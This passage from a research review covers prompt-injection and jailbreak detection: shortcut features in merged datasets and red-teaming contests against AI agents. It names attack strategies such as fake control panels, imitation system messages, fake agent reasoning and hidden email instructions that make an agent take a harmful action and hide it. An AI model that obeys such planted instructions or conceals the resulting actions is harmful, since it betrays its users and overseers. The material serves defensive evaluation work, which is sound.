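For Llama, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of this increase may come from how the held-out AUC was calculated. It pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold for flagging a message ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

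Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids the pooling problem. Six of the datasets have their own test sets, so for each of these Fomin could compare a probe trained on that dataset with one that wasn't.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% |
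| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small gaps mean little, but four gaps are 16 points or more. The Enron result resembles the email example above. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. In Mosscap, every record has the same system prompt with the same password, so a classifier could recognise the whole collection from that text alone.

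Collections with only one label make such shortcuts especially easy, since anything that identifies the collection also reveals the label. But they don't account for the whole problem. The gap between cross-validation and held-out testing still averaged 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets. Fomin left out the sixth, which is 95% attacks.

Good results on one model also did not carry over to another. When InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools, was held out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

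Holding out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar one remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and Fomin found that their messages were unusually alike. Holding out both together lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### Features that depend on one collection

Fomin then looked for shortcuts directly by using a second classifier to identify the dataset each message came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the model's activations, compared with about 6% for guessing. This shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the attack classifier used it.

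To see what the attack classifier used, Fomin trained a version of it on the output of a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature is meant to represent one recognisable idea. This autoencoder had 131,072 features, with about 47 active at once. The dataset classifier was even more accurate on these features, at 96.6%.

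Fomin scored each feature by how much of its weight in the attack classifier survived the loss of a dataset:

r = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight after retraining without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 without the first dataset, 1.7 without the second and 0.06 without the third. Its retention, r, is 0.06 / 2.0, or 0.03. One real feature had a retention of about 0.03 because its weight almost vanished without the Jayavibhav data. A negative retention means the feature switched from counting towards an attack to counting against one, or the reverse.

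Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts barely separated attacks from benign messages. The other six separated them well in the pooled data, so a simple check of how often each feature appears in attacks would have missed these six.

The 28% depends heavily on the cut-off, and would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If one dataset is the only source of a real kind of attack, the feature that detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Weight can also shift between two features that carry similar information when the classifier is retrained.

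Deleting all 14 features lowered average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

### Remedies that failed

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. None came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance, in points |
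|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give messages from small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Give them somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign messages within each dataset | 0.0 |
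| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second remedy is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry some information about attacks. The remedy raised performance on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. These opposite effects make sense if the sign that a message contains tool output is a shortcut on one dataset and useful evidence on another.

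Fomin also checked the datasets for copies and found a 10.5% rate of exact duplicates, all of them benign prompts that appeared in more than one benign collection. A benign prompt in the held-out dataset can therefore still have a copy in another dataset, although Fomin suggests that leaving out a dataset removes this leakage. As a result, the held-out scores on benign messages may be slightly too high. Removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap, as Fomin also expects.

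The audit can't rule out contamination within a dataset. Messages from the same dataset were more alike than messages from different ones, and a random split puts similar messages in both the training and test sets. The gap between 0.996 and 0.912 therefore combines contamination, shortcuts and real differences between kinds of attack, in unknown proportions. It is still a good estimate of how much the usual test can overstate a classifier's performance on a new source of messages.

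### From 91% to 34% on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten already trained guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate classifier overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that accuracy may have fallen because developers had trained their classifiers on the public prompts, a form of contamination, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this.

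The two scores are hard to compare, partly because the sets have different mixtures of prompts. The public set includes about 500 ordinary conversations, which most of the classifiers correctly passed, while only 10 of the new prompts are benign. A classifier that passes nearly everything will therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it is equally poor at catching harmful prompts in both.

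Young's overall figures for benign and harmful prompts allow a rough estimate of this effect. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B classified 51.1% of the public prompts correctly, or about 664. Around 490 of those were benign, so it correctly classified roughly 170 of the 800 harmful prompts, or 21%. The last two columns below apply the same calculation to five of the classifiers. They give ranges because Young doesn't report the score on the 10 new benign prompts separately.

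| Guard classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

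The three best classifiers caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts, but Llama Guard's 26-point fall comes almost entirely from the different mixture of prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest loss, 6.5 points, because it was mediocre on both sets. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both and wrongly blocked about a third of the benign ones, so it would be a poor choice for most services.

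The new harmful prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Many present the request as academic research or a company's security test, and some are arguably harmless. One asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Another asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a third asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. Letting the refund request through might break a shop's rules, but a general safety classifier can't be expected to enforce them. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), which shows that they applied the same standard, but the classifiers' developers may have intended a different one.

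Across the ten classifiers, the miss rate for harmful prompts ranged from 7.8% to 24.4% for different categories of JailbreakBench requests, but was 45.9% for jailbreaks collected from forums. Developers had access to all of these public prompts, so the kind of prompt can make a large difference even when the prompts are public. The miss rate was 73.8% for new prompts with a research framing and 87.3% for new prompts with a business framing.

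Contamination remains possible, especially for Qwen3Guard, whose performance fell the most. A better test would pair each public prompt with a new one of the same kind, such as an explicit request on the same JailbreakBench topic. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of the public prompts and far fewer of the new ones, memorisation would be the most likely explanation. If it did equally well on both but still missed the business requests, the problem would be the unfamiliar framing.

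### From a perfect score to zero

Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardNet* that ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector fell even further, from an F1 of 1.000 on 50 test prompts to 0.000 on another 200. A language model wrote the first set, a mix of benign messages, injections and jailbreaks, probably borrowing partly from well-known attacks. The second set came from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the detector had memorised attacks and failed completely on those published after its release.

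The 200 JailbreakBench prompts are 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, with no jailbreak wrappers. A plain question about robbing a vending machine has a harmful goal but isn't an attack attempt, so an injection detector shouldn't flag it. ProtectAI's detector flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, which is close to the correct result for an injection detector.

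Fomin's results for existing classifiers support this explanation.

| Guard classifier | Plain harmful requests flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | Benign messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI Guard v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |

The two classifiers have nearly opposite strengths. ProtectAI's detector still recognised most jailbreaks in collections that Neves and colleagues hadn't used, so its score of zero on plain requests doesn't show that it had merely memorised attacks. But it isn't reliable, because it caught only 8.0% of indirect injections, which it is also meant to detect. Llama Guard is strongest at detecting harmful content, which may also explain its poor result in Young's test, where about 700 of the 800 public harmful prompts were jailbreaks. Forum jailbreaks often only give the model a persona and contain no harmful request.

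Neves and colleagues describe the F1 scores on JailbreakBench as the best that each classifier achieved at any threshold, but that is inconsistent with the zero. Flagging all 200 prompts would give a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.667, so no classifier's best score can be lower. The zero is presumably the result at one fixed threshold. GuardNet, the system that Neves and colleagues built, had an F1 of 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

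To test for memorisation, a researcher could put the same harmful and harmless requests into two groups of wrappers, one published before the detector's release and one after. A detector that had memorised old attacks would do much better on the first group. The harmless requests would show whether the detector was just flagging every wrapper.

### Human-written attacks that did carry over

Some training on human attacks has carried over well to other kinds of attack. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to strengthen a model's own refusals without changing its weights. The method works on attention heads, which pass information between words, and learns to turn the output of about a fifth of them up or down depending on the prompt.

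In one experiment, the training data contained just 15 human-written jailbreaks and 15 benign prompts. The team tested the result on five models, using 235 prompts for each of nine types of attack. The models rejected 98.3% of the attacks on average. For comparison, the team trained on 15 plain harmful requests or on 15 attacks from GCG, Zou and colleagues' program that searches for text to add to a request. The table averages the results over the five models.

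| Harmful training prompts | All nine types rejected | Human-written attacks rejected | PAIR attacks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2% | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| Human-written attacks | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| GCG attacks | 97.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% |

Eight of the nine types were new to the models trained on human-written attacks. They were plain requests, the automated attack PAIR, and six attacks that use a model's internal gradients to search for effective text. Those six work in similar ways, so they are not six independent tests. Models trained on human-written attacks stopped more PAIR attacks than models trained on plain requests or GCG attacks did. This is the most interesting result because PAIR's attacks are fluent text, like the attacks people write.

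Most of the improvement came from plain requests without jailbreaks, which alone raised the average from 71.2% to 96.4%. Human-written attacks added about two points. The original models already rejected between 43% and 87% of the attacks, so the method could build on existing refusals, and the training examples used refusals in each model's own style. A new classifier has to learn from its examples how to distinguish attacks from benign messages, which may be harder.

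Adding human-written attacks to the training data only slightly worsened the models' results on the benign tests. The resulting models gave helpful replies to 97.0% of ordinary requests. They wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, compared with 8.6% for the original models.

Obidov and colleagues held out types of attack, but they drew their harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench, and don't report keeping any of these four collections for testing only. Fomin's results show why that matters, though they concern classifiers. The models in Obidov's experiment learned to resist unfamiliar techniques from 15 examples, but it didn't test them on unfamiliar sources of harmful or benign text, or against attackers who adapt to the defence.

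### What happens when collections are merged

Merging collections makes training data more varied and can improve a classifier. GuardNet's first version had an F1 of 0.46 on a collection outside its training data. After Neves and colleagues added more datasets without changing the design, it scored 0.87 on held-out data. They later removed sources whose licences were too restrictive, and F1 fell by about 0.16. Longer training on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. Before the removal, the training data included forum jailbreaks, HackAPrompt and human red-team conversations.

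Merging datasets also puts different definitions under one label. Another GuardNet version scored about 0.95 on most of its sources but only 0.65 on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harmful content. Neves and colleagues attribute the lower score to the limits of their small networks, and they may well be right. But the classifier also had to use a single "attack" label both for text containing a jailbreak and for text on a harmful topic.

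Errors in one source can spread in the same way. Suppose a collector splits 1,000 role-play attacks into 12 sentences each and labels every sentence an "attack". If only two sentences in each role-play are suspicious, 10,000 of the 12,000 "attacks" are harmless sentences, such as the one about the repairman wiping his hands on his overalls.

A second team adds benign chat messages and splits everything at random into training and test sets. The wrong labels end up in both, so the test counts a classifier as correct when it flags harmless bits of story, and the high score hides the mistake. A third team then adds this dataset to a pool that already contains the original role-plays. Leave-one-dataset-out testing works only if the datasets come from separate sources, but the same attacks now appear under two names, so holding out one dataset leaves those attacks in the training data.

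*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews with 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets to show how this inheritance happens in practice. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones, but this split doesn't show how common reuse is, because the team invited equal numbers of both groups. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so company practice may differ.

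People reused datasets for practical reasons. Some had few to choose from when they began, and one picked a dataset that earlier papers had used because it made comparison fairer. But they usually adopted the dataset's definition of harm too. One practitioner measured offensive replies with a classifier based on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and described the definition of toxicity as inherited from that project. Later research on different models therefore used a standard that crowdworkers had applied to chatbots in 2020.

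Automatic filters can also pass on a definition. Another practitioner selected adversarial prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard, as WildTeaming did, so anyone who trains on those prompts inherits both tools' blind spots.

Reused collections can also be less varied than they look. A practitioner who worked with BeaverTails said that it listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most were rewordings of the same ones. Another found that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. If the data were split randomly, such rewordings would contaminate the test set in the same way as shared wrappers.

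Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that practitioners rarely challenged the definitions they had inherited. One practitioner who did removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels didn't match his understanding of copyright infringement. That may have improved his data, but the prompts remain in everyone else's copies, and his results now cover a different set of requests from other HarmBench scores. If each record kept its original source, label and definition, later users could make the same correction or undo it. They could also group records by original source before choosing which to hold out.

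## 2025 to 2026: prize competitions against AI agents and restricted release of the attacks

Merged collections disagree partly because someone has to judge whether a piece of text is an attack or a harmful answer. AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Attacks on them require less of this judgement because a successful attack often ends in an action that a program can check.

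Suppose the company that stocks the vending machine has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates prices. The pupil sends an email with a hidden instruction to set the price of a can to zero. A program can check whether the attack worked by searching the agent's log for a call to the pricing tool with that product and price, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was detailed or convincing enough. But the record must contain more than a chat log does, because a developer needs the user's request, the available tools, the agent's earlier steps and the exact place where the attacker's text went in to rerun the attack.

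### The 2025 agent contest

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. Participants tried to elicit 44 target behaviours, such as a medical clerk's assistant revealing another patient's records. They could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded.

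Some of the behaviours involved writing prohibited content, which a program can't easily check. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts. Appeals mostly correct wrongly rejected attacks, because participants have no good reason to dispute an attack that was wrongly accepted.

The contest's success rate depends on the denominator. Gray Swan (2025) counts successes per chat, which gives 1.5% for the most resistant model, 6.5% for the least resistant and about 3.5% overall. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average of 12.7% per user session, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Participants got every model to show every behaviour, so the rate per behaviour is 100%.

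The main leaderboard ranked people by the number of distinct breaks. The top five each had exactly 924 out of 968 combinations of model and behaviour, so they had probably run out of combinations that counted. This kind of scoring rewards writing one template and pasting it into every scenario.

To build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, the team filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and behaviour, which gave 4,700 attacks. It then ran them on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten attacks most models did so on close to 100%. These rates are high partly because every attack had already worked on some model. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. One template, with only the harmful task changed,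 succeeded on 58% of behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B.

### LLMail-Inject and the b3 benchmark

For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) had 839 participants send emails to a simulated assistant. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past any detector and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The records show which of these steps each email completed. The table covers the main phase, which ended in February 2025.

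| | Emails not detected | Emails detected |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about 180,000 | about 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 (4%) | 34,000 (19%) |
| Address and content were also correct | 3,000 (2%) | 21,400 (12%) |

The detected emails were several times better at hijacking the assistant than those that weren't detected. Attackers seem to face a trade-off, since wording that commands a model is also easier to recognise. But part of the gap may come from levels that had no detector and instead reformatted the emails as a defence, which left one of the two models barely able to follow any instructions.

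Keeping only the complete successes would discard most of the emails that can hijack a model. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest training detectors on the about 29,000 distinct emails that triggered the tool, and testing them on the about 3,000 that also evaded the defences.

A second phase blocked the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them, so participants had to write new ones. Microsoft's text classifier had caught 60% of the tool-triggering emails from the first phase, but only 43% of those from the second. When replayed against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the contest's emails succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% for attacks from older benchmarks built from fixed templates.

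Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) collected the attacks for *Breaking Agent Backbones* through Gandalf Agent Breaker, a game run by the security company Lakera. Its 947 players wrote 194,331 distinct attacks on ten simulated applications, and 10,935 succeeded. The team reran every successful attack on all seven models from the game. It kept the seven attacks with the highest average score for each application at each of three difficulty levels. The b3 benchmark therefore has 210 attacks, about 0.1% of those collected. These attacks averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the attacks the team released publicly.

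### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest is the best documented. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks by attacking 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email (18), write code (15) or operate a screen (8). Each scenario was a saved conversation with one gap for the attacker's text, which could be a product review, a code comment or an advertisement. Participants saw the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. The agent then had one turn to act.

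Dziemian and colleagues regard the resulting success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. The bound isn't strict, though, because a real attacker might have more time or better software.

In most scenarios, an attack had to cause harm and also hide it. In the vending-machine example, the agent would have to set the price to zero and then tell the owner only that it had dealt with the emails. A program checked for the harmful action, and a language model that didn't see the attacker's text scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether the reply revealed the attack. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The team based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on this data,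 so the concealment labels are probably noisier than the action labels.

Because an attack must also be concealed to count as a success, some attempts recorded as failures still made the agent take the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about 53% of those cases also satisfied the language-model judge, so its official attack success rate was 8.5%. A developer who trained a detector on this data and treated every failure as harmless would mislabel many real hijackings.

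The table shows how the number of records shrank. The first three counts exclude exact copies.

| Stage | Records | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 271,588 | Every attempt |
| Submissions | 67,634 | Attempts that participants asked the judges to check |
| Successes | 8,648 | Submissions that passed every judge in the scenario |
| Benchmark | 2,679 | Up to nine successes for each model and behaviour |

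The overall ASR is 3.2% when measured over all chats and 12.8% when measured over submissions. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit, so most of the 204,000 unsubmitted chats probably failed. But no judge checked them during the contest, so "not submitted" is weaker evidence of failure than "judged unsuccessful".

#### One model, 0.5% and 35%

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 chats, but participants still triggered 13 of the 37 behaviours in the main rounds (35%) at least once. The 0.5% rate reflects how much work an attacker needs.

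If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each of the 37 behaviours would have received about 324. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the chance of triggering a given behaviour at least once would be 1 − 0.995³²⁴, or 80%, so participants should have triggered about 30 behaviours. They triggered far fewer, which means that the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, that people concentrated their attempts there, or both. A developer would learn more from the success rate for each scenario than from the overall success rate or the number of behaviours triggered.

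#### Tagging the strategies

To find out how the attacks worked, the team had a language model tag each submission with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which language models summarised and cut to a short list. After manual inspection, 27 strategies remained. The team then labelled all the attempts using this list and found about four strategies in each.

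The strategies were poor predictors of success. Fake reasoning, written to look like the agent's own thoughts, had the highest ASR at 4.3%, but 24 of the 27 strategies, including claims of urgency and imitation system messages, fell between 3.0% and 4.3%. Most attempts combined several strategies, which brings the averages closer together, and a prolific participant can shift the rate for a favourite strategy. The tags are more useful for checking what a dataset covers than for identifying its strongest attacks. They could also be used to hold out a strategy for testing, although this would remove many examples of other strategies too.

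### What exact-match deduplication leaves

The team removed exact copies using MD5, a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, so a template reused with a new goal stays in the data, as also happens with jailbreak wrappers. The team compared texts only within each combination of model and behaviour, so a text used unchanged against nine models could remain as nine records.

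To find near-copies, Dziemian and colleagues converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked attacks whose lists had a similarity above 0.8. They kept groups of linked attacks that covered at least three scenarios.

| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated world with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
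| A formal document that replaces the usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| A visually formatted list of high-priority rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| A fake setting for the agent's ethics | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless text followed by harmful commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Four people wrote all 98 attacks in the first four groups. There was more repetition than the 117 attacks in the table show, because the search left out near-copies that appeared in only one or two scenarios.

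Splitting the data into training and test sets by person would keep each of the first four groups intact, but not the last one, which nine people wrote. A developer therefore needs to put two records in the same set if they share an author or closely resemble each other. The resulting blocks can be awkwardly large, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Abdelnabi and colleagues similarly recommend splitting their email data by team and phase.

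Repetition can also make a training set look more useful than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may be the same attack repeated. The number of distinct templates and authors indicates variety better than the number of successful attacks.

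### Attacks that transfer between models

An attack that works on several models is useful for testing but dangerous to publish. To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues replayed the benchmark on the 13 contest models and two others, leaving out the screen-based scenarios for models that can't process images. Each rate below is the share of recorded attacks that succeeded on replay.

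| Source of the attacks | Replayed on | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Each of the other models | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150 attacks) | Each of the other models | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 attacks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | More vulnerable models | 25–64% |

Successful attacks usually transferred from strong models to weaker ones, but rarely from weak models to the strongest. ART showed the same pattern and also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

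Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental flaws in how models follow instructions. But differences in attack strength alone would produce much the same pattern, in which attacks transfer more readily from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. Suppose attacks have strengths from 1 to 10 and succeed when their strength exceeds a model's defences. Only attacks of strength 10 break a model with defences of 9, and they also break every weaker model. Any attack of strength 3 or more breaks a model with defences of 2, but most of these would fail against the stronger model. The pattern alone therefore can't show that attacks on strong models exploit a different kind of flaw.

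The contest also makes transfer look somewhat easier than it is. Participants could develop an attack on one model and then adapt it for another, so the "source" in the table is the model on which an attack succeeded, which may not be the one it was developed on. The results for Opus come from only 44 attacks, so each rate could be off by about 15 percentage points, or more if some of the attacks are near-copies. Attacks often failed even when replayed on their source model, although they worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Some failures to transfer are therefore due to chance, since each attack was tried only once.

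Transfer also makes a benchmark score depend on which models the attacks came from. Opus had an ASR of 2.5% on the full benchmark, but most of the attacks in it were found on weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was the source of 344, nearly eight times as many as Opus. The limit of nine per model and behaviour only partly corrects this imbalance. A benchmark with equal numbers from each source would contain more of the attacks that work on strong models, so ASRs would probably be higher. Reporting a separate rate for each source avoids choosing a single mixture.

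### Who gets to see the attacks

The contests produced similar data but released very different amounts of it.

| Collection | Available to the public | Held back or shared privately |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Paper and leaderboard results | Attacks kept for a private leaderboard; sponsoring labs received the contest data |
| LLMail-Inject | All attacks, labels and contest software | One commercial classifier, though its verdicts are public |
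| b3 | Test software and weaker attacks | The 210 strongest attacks |
| Arena | Test software and 95 attacks | The other attacks |

The 95 public attacks from the Arena all worked on Qwen, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and failed on every closed model. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The full data went to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its security tests and advise on future contests.

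The case for restriction is strongest for attacks that transfer. Anyone who obtained the 44 attacks that broke Opus would have text that worked on other leading models about half the time or more, and the fake control panel needs only small changes to fit a new task. Publication also spoils a benchmark, because developers can train on the attacks deliberately or collect them by accident with other web text. Bazinska and colleagues cite both misuse and overfitting as reasons for withholding their best attacks. They argue that the rest can be released because each attack is closely tied to its setting, and they planned to contact the affected companies first so that the companies could patch their models.

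Open release also lets outside researchers recheck the labels, search for near-copies and build defences for developers who have no contest data of their own. Several problems in earlier jailbreak collections were found only because other people could read the records. A public sample chosen for its weakness is a poor substitute, because a detector that catches all 95 of the released Arena attacks may still miss the ones that break strong models. The difference in strength can be as large as that between the scores of 0.18 and 0.56 in b3.

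Restricted sharing can also make comparisons unfair. If a lab trains on the attacks it received, its next model's score on them is contaminated, while a developer outside the arrangement has not seen them before testing. Labs could avoid this by agreeing to keep some attacks for testing only, or the organisers could withhold some from everyone.

Abdelnabi and colleagues released their data in full. They had told participants in advance that they would, the data contains no personal information, and the simulated task is narrow. They argue that the defensive value justifies the risk, and note that no attack in the second phase beat GPT-4o mini with all the defences combined. But the attacks had an ASR of 22.8% on GPT-5, a later model, and 37% when the team moved them to a simulated coding agent. Waiting until attacks are old therefore doesn't guarantee that they have stopped working.

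The Arena's organisers also offer to run the full benchmark for other researchers on request. Outsiders can then get a score on strong attacks without seeing the text, but they can't inspect the labels. That seems a reasonable compromise for attacks that still work on current models. Attacks that repeatedly fail on current models are much easier to publish, if the organisers replace them in the test.

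### Renewing the tests

Gray Swan replaces old attacks by repeating the contest. Gray Swan held further Arena rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is one of the developers that have since reported how new models perform in the Arena. A larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, followed in October. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes, new scenarios each week until 2 November, and sponsorship from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection.

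Repeated contests bring in new human ideas, but they are expensive and depend on a limited number of skilled people. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to keep its community of about 15,000 engaged.

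Results from different rounds are also hard to compare. The attack success rate may fall from one round to the next because the models improved, the scenarios were harder, or the best attackers did not take part. Including one unchanged model in every round would help, because a fall in its attack success rate could not come from better training.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest in March and April 2026 that collected programs instead of prompts. Participants submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, all built around the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Unlike a recorded prompt, a program can generate a new attack for each new target. In a baseline test of 50 battles per scenario, the ASR was above 70% in seven of the 21 scenarios and below 20% in nine. With this range of difficulty, the scenarios can measure both stronger and weaker systems, at least for models of about that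 size.

#### Rebuilding a benchmark automatically

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) renew a jailbreak benchmark without new human attackers. Their three-step method starts from 200 HarmBench goals.

1. Run several existing attack programs against four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of wrapped requests.
2. Try every prompt in the pool on all four models and count how many it breaks.
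3. Keep the 500 prompts that break the most models, and use that fixed set to test other models.

The last step relies on transfer. On ten models not used to build the benchmark, the selected prompts had an average ASR of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool, 63.2% for a sample from WildJailbreak, and 18.4% for the plain HarmBench requests.

A higher ASR doesn't always make a better benchmark. If nearly every prompt breaks nearly every model, the models' scores bunch together. The selection with the highest ASR covered only 77.5% of the goals. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the best prompts for each goal in turn, the average ASR fell to 73.3%, but the benchmark covered every goal, and the share of model pairs that could be confidently distinguished rose from 71.1% to 84.4%.

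A renewed benchmark is useful for tracking progress only if it ranks models in roughly the same way as the old one. The team rebuilt its benchmark without any of the original prompts and compared the rankings of ten models with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Ten models form 45 pairs. The result, 0.822, means that the two versions disagreed about four of them:

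(41 − 4) / 45 = 0.822

Replacing the prompts removes contamination from copied text but not from copied style, because the new prompts come from the same attack programs and the same 200 goals. A model trained on the old set could recognise both. Adding new attack programs would help, and Zhang and colleagues found that using more programs and more models in the construction stage also made the benchmark more effective. The method doesn't test for over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues recommend using it alongside red teaming, since it can only recombine attack methods that somebody has already programmed.

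## 2025 to 2026: adaptive attackers and training by self-play

Even a regularly renewed benchmark consists of attacks written before their writers saw the defence being tested. A real attacker can study the defence and revise the attack after each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could do this. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but these attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In 2026 OpenAI built the same kind of attacker into training, using a model that learns to attack the company's other models.

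### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

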